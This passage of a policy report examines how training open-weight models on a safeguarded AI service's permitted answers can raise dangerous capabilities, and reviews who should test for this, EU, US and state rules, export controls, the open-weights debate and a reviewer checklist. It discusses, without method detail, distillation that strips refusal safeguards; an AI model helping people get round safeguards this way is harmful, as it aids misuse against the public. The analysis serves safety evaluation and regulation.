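| Open weights | The trained score is below the threshold today, but an expected teacher would push it over | Offer the model as a service if it passes the tests for one, and review the decision as defences improve |
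| Open weights | The trained score is above the threshold, but existing open models reach the same score with the same training | Release in stages, so that defenders can prepare |
| Open weights | The trained score is above the threshold and above what existing open models can reach | Keep the weights private, and offer a service only if it passes the tests for one |
| Either | The tests are too weak to tell | Give access only to vetted testers until there is better evidence |

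## What governments and outside reviewers can require

Separate tests of a service and an open-weight model can miss what the two make possible together. A regulator therefore has to decide which company must run a combined test, and make sure that company is able to run it.

### Who should run the test

Suppose one company launches a safeguarded service in March and another publishes an open-weight model in June. Nobody could run the combined test in March because the open model didn't exist yet. Before publishing in June, the second company could train its model on the service's answers and keep the weights private if the result was bad. The service's owner could test the open model only after publication, when it could do no more than tighten its own filters. If the open model had come out first, the service's owner would have had the better chance to run the test and act on the result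 before release.

| Who must test | What they can do | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The service provider | Train published open models on its own permitted outputs, and restrict the answers that teach them most | Open models that nobody has published yet |
| The publisher of weights | Train its unreleased model on existing services' answers, and withhold it | Services that launch later, or whose terms forbid the training |
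| Both | Test each new release with the models already available | Pairs of models that are both unreleased |
| A public institute | Test unreleased models from both sides in confidence | Models that companies don't hand over |

Testing is easier for a service provider than for a publisher, which needs answers from somebody else's service. A provider can download any published model without asking permission, produce as many permitted outputs as it likes, and measure its own model without safeguards.

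If the duty fell on providers alone, a model trained on their outputs could still cross a capability threshold without anyone having to check it before release. Suppose the threshold is 60, a provider's model scores 80 without safeguards, and training on its permitted outputs closes 40% of the difference between the two models' scores. A new open model that scores 50 before this training would score 62 after it. Its publisher would have no duty to find this out, and the provider would learn of it only once the weights were public.

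If only the publishers of open models have a duty to check, the rule fails when a service launches after the model is published. In the earlier example, the open model passed with a trained score of 50, but that score rose to 62 after a stronger service launched, and the company behind the service would have no duty to check.

The simplest rule that covers both cases is to require whoever makes a new release to test it with the models already available. This puts the duty on the company that can still reconsider the release. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and here that is usually the company about to release something.

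The rule doesn't require anyone to test every pair at once. Five services and eight open models make 40 pairs, but a sixth service adds only eight more, and its developer could start with the two or three open models most likely to learn from it.

A public institute could test two unreleased models together, which neither company can do alone. If a law required service providers to license their outputs for safety tests, the institute also wouldn't have to depend on their permission. CAISI and AISI already test open-weight models, so some of the expertise exists. But the institute would hold unreleased weights, collections of useful answers and the dangerous student models it had trained, so it would need very good security. It makes sense to leave routine tests to companies and have the institute handle cases where a score is close to a threshold or a competitor refuses permission.

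#### Testing and monitoring need different access

A duty to watch for people who collect a model's answers for distillation would be harder to assign. CNAS notes that when customers use a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, their requests go to the cloud company, and the model's developer may see little or nothing. Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model providers. A law that required only developers to detect distillation would miss these customers.

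The training test doesn't need customer records, because the developer can generate the answers itself. If filters differ between routes to the model, the developer should use the route with the weakest filters.

CNAS also warns that measuring how much distillation has helped Chinese developers overall would mean training a model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost doesn't excuse a company from running a safety test, because fine-tuning an existing model to test one dangerous skill is a much smaller job. CNAS also wants more controlled experiments on what distillation adds.

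### What current rules cover

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of the most advanced ones. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks "that may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Training another model on a model's answers is arguably a use of the original model, so the duty to assess and reduce risks could cover it. But Article 55 doesn't mention distillation or explicitly require providers to test what another model could learn from their model's outputs.

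One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, lists the risk of models "training other models". This risk appears next to self-replication, so the drafters probably had in mind models that act on their own rather than people who save a model's answers to train another.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers that Article 55 covers. The chapter calls for a safety margin that allows for, among other things, capability improvements after the assessment. A provider could use this margin to allow for stronger teachers, but the Code leaves the size of the margin to the provider's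 judgement.

Signatories to the Code normally have to arrange independent external evaluations, but they can claim an exemption if they show that their model is "similarly safe" to one already on the market that has complied with the Code. The comparison covers benchmark scores and other characteristics such as architecture, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

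Benchmark scores are a weak test of similarity when people can train the models further. In an earlier example, two open models both scored 30, but training on the same permitted outputs raised one to 50 and the other to 58. A hosted model could also match an older one on every benchmark while producing answers that improve a student model more. A reviewer should therefore ask anyone claiming the exemption to report both models' scores after training.

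Under a similar exception, signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Outsiders may then be unable to check the safety comparison.

The person who trains the student will usually have no duties as a provider. The European Commission suggests in its 2025 guidelines that someone who modifies a model should be treated as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand answers takes a tiny fraction of that. A small open model may also have been trained with less computing power than the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, even if it learns well from a stronger teacher. In that case, only the teacher's provider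 has a duty to assess systemic risk, and Article 55 doesn't specifically require it to examine the student.

#### US federal policy

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. In it, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reports. He also warned that their makers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to ASIS International.

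A student model can be weaker than its teacher and still be more dangerous to the public if nothing makes it refuse harmful requests. But the memorandum's remedies focus on protecting American companies, and none of them requires anyone to measure how dangerous a student has become. Newsday reports that the administration promised to work with these companies to identify the campaigns. CNAS describes the other planned steps as helping companies defend themselves and holding the foreign entities accountable.

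The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of extraction campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The assessments would describe who copied what, but an evaluator would also need to know what the copying made possible.

Existing law gives companies limited help against distillation. LawAI doubts that trade secret law covers mass distillation, because a legitimate user could get the same kind of answers. It says the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, which the operators in OpenAI's September report were trying to get. Even a successful claim would protect the company that owns the teacher model rather than the public.

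Federal guidance on misuse comes closer to what an assessor needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised developers in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second draft, January 2025) to judge a model by what it adds to the risk from existing tools. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer who follows it still has to decide whether "existing tools" includes the student models that people could already train.

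#### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. One exclusion from its definition of that risk covers information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that a competitor's model provides the same information.

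The second exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer would struggle to use this exclusion when its service's answers account for most of a student model's dangerous skill. But the harm may still fall outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires an incident involving a *frontier model*, one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A small student trained on a frontier model's answers may not qualify as a frontier model itself, although it is the model that causes the harm.

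New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing power for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That threshold would cover a rival laboratory but not a small group with a rented machine. Lawmakers later amended the Act, so the definitions in the final text may differ.

### Four answers to the same problem

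People who agree that distillation matters still disagree about what to do, partly because they worry about different risks. In a reply that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States. His second is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. A policy can do a lot to reduce the first risk while doing almost nothing to prevent misuse.

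#### Restrict open weights

When Amodei wrote, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He opposes such a ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His argument is convincing on misuse, because a ban on business use would leave the weights online, and a malicious user who can reach a score of 50 with them today could still do so.

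A ban on publishing weights would do more, because it would keep stronger student models from becoming available. It would apply only to developers within the government's jurisdiction and would not affect models people have already downloaded. It could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

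Restrictions on access also become less effective over time. In the model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), more actors find an AI ability worth acquiring as it gets cheaper to reproduce, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. Distillation is one way that reproduction gets cheaper. A restriction can still be useful if it gives defenders time to prepare, but a government that relies on one should say how it will use that time.

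Governments can impose safety duties on developers of open models without banning the models. A commentator in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that these developers, like any others, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

#### Use export controls

Governments can use export controls to restrict a hosted model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to make its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models available to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards, while access to Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's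 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

No government could do the same to weights on thousands of private computers. Khawam concludes that controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips and hosted services are likely candidates, because a regulator can find the companies that supply them. In the June episode, a broad order cut off every legitimate customer for nearly three weeks, but anyone who had already saved the models' answers could keep training on them.

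The law on access to models through online interfaces is unsettled. Ten days before the order, CNAS wrote that the Commerce Department did not consider such access a controlled item. The department then required a licence for this kind of access.

China is also considering controls. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports in July that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) about limits that could cover sending model weights abroad. That same month, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. By October there was a formal proposal for new export controls. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

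If China restricted its models, the strongest open student models might stop improving for a while. An assessor then couldn't assume that a better open model would soon make an older one irrelevant, so the older model's safety margin would matter for longer.

#### Restrict distillation and access to services

CNAS wants the government to make distillation easier to detect and more costly for the people who do it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would confirm that companies can share warning signs without breaking antitrust or privacy law. Companies would run a shared database of suspicious patterns without exchanging the text of customers' prompts. The National Security Agency would help them identify who is doing it.

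The penalties would come in stages. First, the Commerce Department would add foreign resellers of unauthorised access to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. An emergency presidential order would then ban American companies from providing AI services to designated foreign firms. Chinese developers that carried on would face full financial sanctions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* includes similar proposals and adds minimum defensive standards that NIST would lead.

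These measures could work against large companies that need American customers, banks or chips, but they would do much less to stop a small group that collects a few thousand answers from an ordinary account. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation would also exclude a domestic group planning an attack. None of CNAS's recommendations would require a developer to test what a student model gains from its model's outputs.

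Sanctions could still reduce misuse indirectly, by making the next generation of open models weaker. If a model scores 30 instead of 40 before training, and training closes 40% of the gap to a teacher that scores 80, the trained model scores 50 instead of 56. The reduction shrinks from 10 points to 6 because the weaker model gains more from training, so a regulator who counted the full 10 points would overestimate the benefit.

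Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that banning distillation itself would be a mistake. He says a ban would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading laboratories and disadvantage everyone else. He would punish large-scale fraud instead. That fairly distinguishes honest from dishonest business, but it doesn't identify which student models are dangerous.

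#### Look beyond technical measures

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) examines whether technical defences could deter distillation by raising its cost or making the student models worse. It concludes that these defences alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil, and that governments might need broader policy tools.

RAND is concerned with America's technological lead, and its argument is strongest for rival laboratories. A company that could save years of research has good reason to keep paying for new ways around each defence, but a group with $1,000 and no specialist may give up when the cost rises. Technical measures may therefore be more useful against casual misuse than RAND's conclusion suggests, though they would not help once a laboratory published the model it had trained on another model's outputs.

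#### Keep weights open and invest in defence

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 70 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although most of their models are closed, and Anthropic did not sign.

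The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They think that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want governments to expand access to computing power and shared evaluation tools. They also ask policymakers not to confuse distillation, which they regard as a normal technique, with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

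The weakest part of the letter is its call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Harm from published weights can only be demonstrated once it is too late to withhold them, so regulators have a reason to ask for tests before publication.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter. He calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. But he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where an attacker might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to deploy. He wants chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

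Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Experiments could settle part of their disagreement about attackers and defenders, and the answer may differ between cybersecurity and biology.

Of the proposals, Amodei's tests target misuse most directly, but they would have to include training open models on the permitted outputs of hosted models. Amodei also thinks that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that self-interest might lead China to cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

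A Manhattan Institute proposal, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, would protect laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety and against distillation. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule could put pressure on the evaluators. The deal would be safer if a failed evaluation postponed the release but the company kept its legal protection.

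Some of these measures are compatible, such as sharing warnings about large campaigns, publishing a model that has passed its tests, and investing in defence. But a reviewer can't use any of them to determine whether a particular release is safe, so a government that adopts all of them still has to ask developers for evidence.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who receives a developer's risk report can look for six items:

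| Item | What the report should state | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Which existing models and tools the developer compared the release with, and whether it trained them first | Any claim that the release adds little risk has no clear meaning |
| Actors | The attacker's skill, money, time and access to hosted models | The result may hold only for people who type prompts |
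| Other models | Which students and teachers the developer considered, with versions and dates | The result covers the model alone |
| Training tests | Scores before and after training on permitted outputs, with controls and the number of answers | Nobody knows how much a student would gain, and it would be wrong to assume zero |
| Margin | The distance to the capability threshold, and the teacher's score the developer allowed for | The result may fail as soon as a stronger service launches |
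| Expiry date | A date and a set of events after which the result no longer counts | The reviewer should treat the next major release as the end of its validity |

A missing item doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A developer may have left out the training test because its model is far too weak to benefit, and a small experiment could confirm that. But a developer that leaves out an item should narrow its claim. It needs all six items to support "This release adds no significant risk," while "We found no dangerous help when we prompted this model in May" can be true without the last four.

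The items also depend on one another. If a report describes an attacker with $1 million but tests only prompts, the reviewer learns little about that attacker. A strong baseline that includes trained students is only a guess if the report gives no scores for them.

The expiry date should follow from the margin. In the example where an open model scores 30 and the threshold is 60, the result holds until some service's model scores more than 105. If the best model now scores 80 and the leading services improve by about 4 points a month, that will take roughly six months:

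$$\frac{105 - 80}{4} \approx 6.3.$$

The developer could set the assessment to expire after five months, or sooner if a service passes 105. Expiry can lead to new filters or a withdrawal if the model is hosted, but if the weights are published, it mainly serves to warn defenders not to rely on the old result.

Developers can meet most of these demands without helping anyone misuse a model. They can publish the scores, dates, model versions and the kinds of attacker they assumed, and show the training data and methods only to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to refuse, and Toner told the Senate that intellectual property concerns must not become an excuse to withhold information about risk. Signatories of the EU's Code already have to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, so a later reviewer could compare an old result with what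 happened afterwards.

Many of the entries will be blank at first, since only one of the 37 open-weight model families in RAND's review met all four of its proposed evaluation approaches. A regulator could begin by requiring developers to fill in the baseline, the actors and the other models, which takes little more than the time to write them down. It could require the training tests only above a certain level of capability, and give smaller developers access to a public institute that would run the tests.
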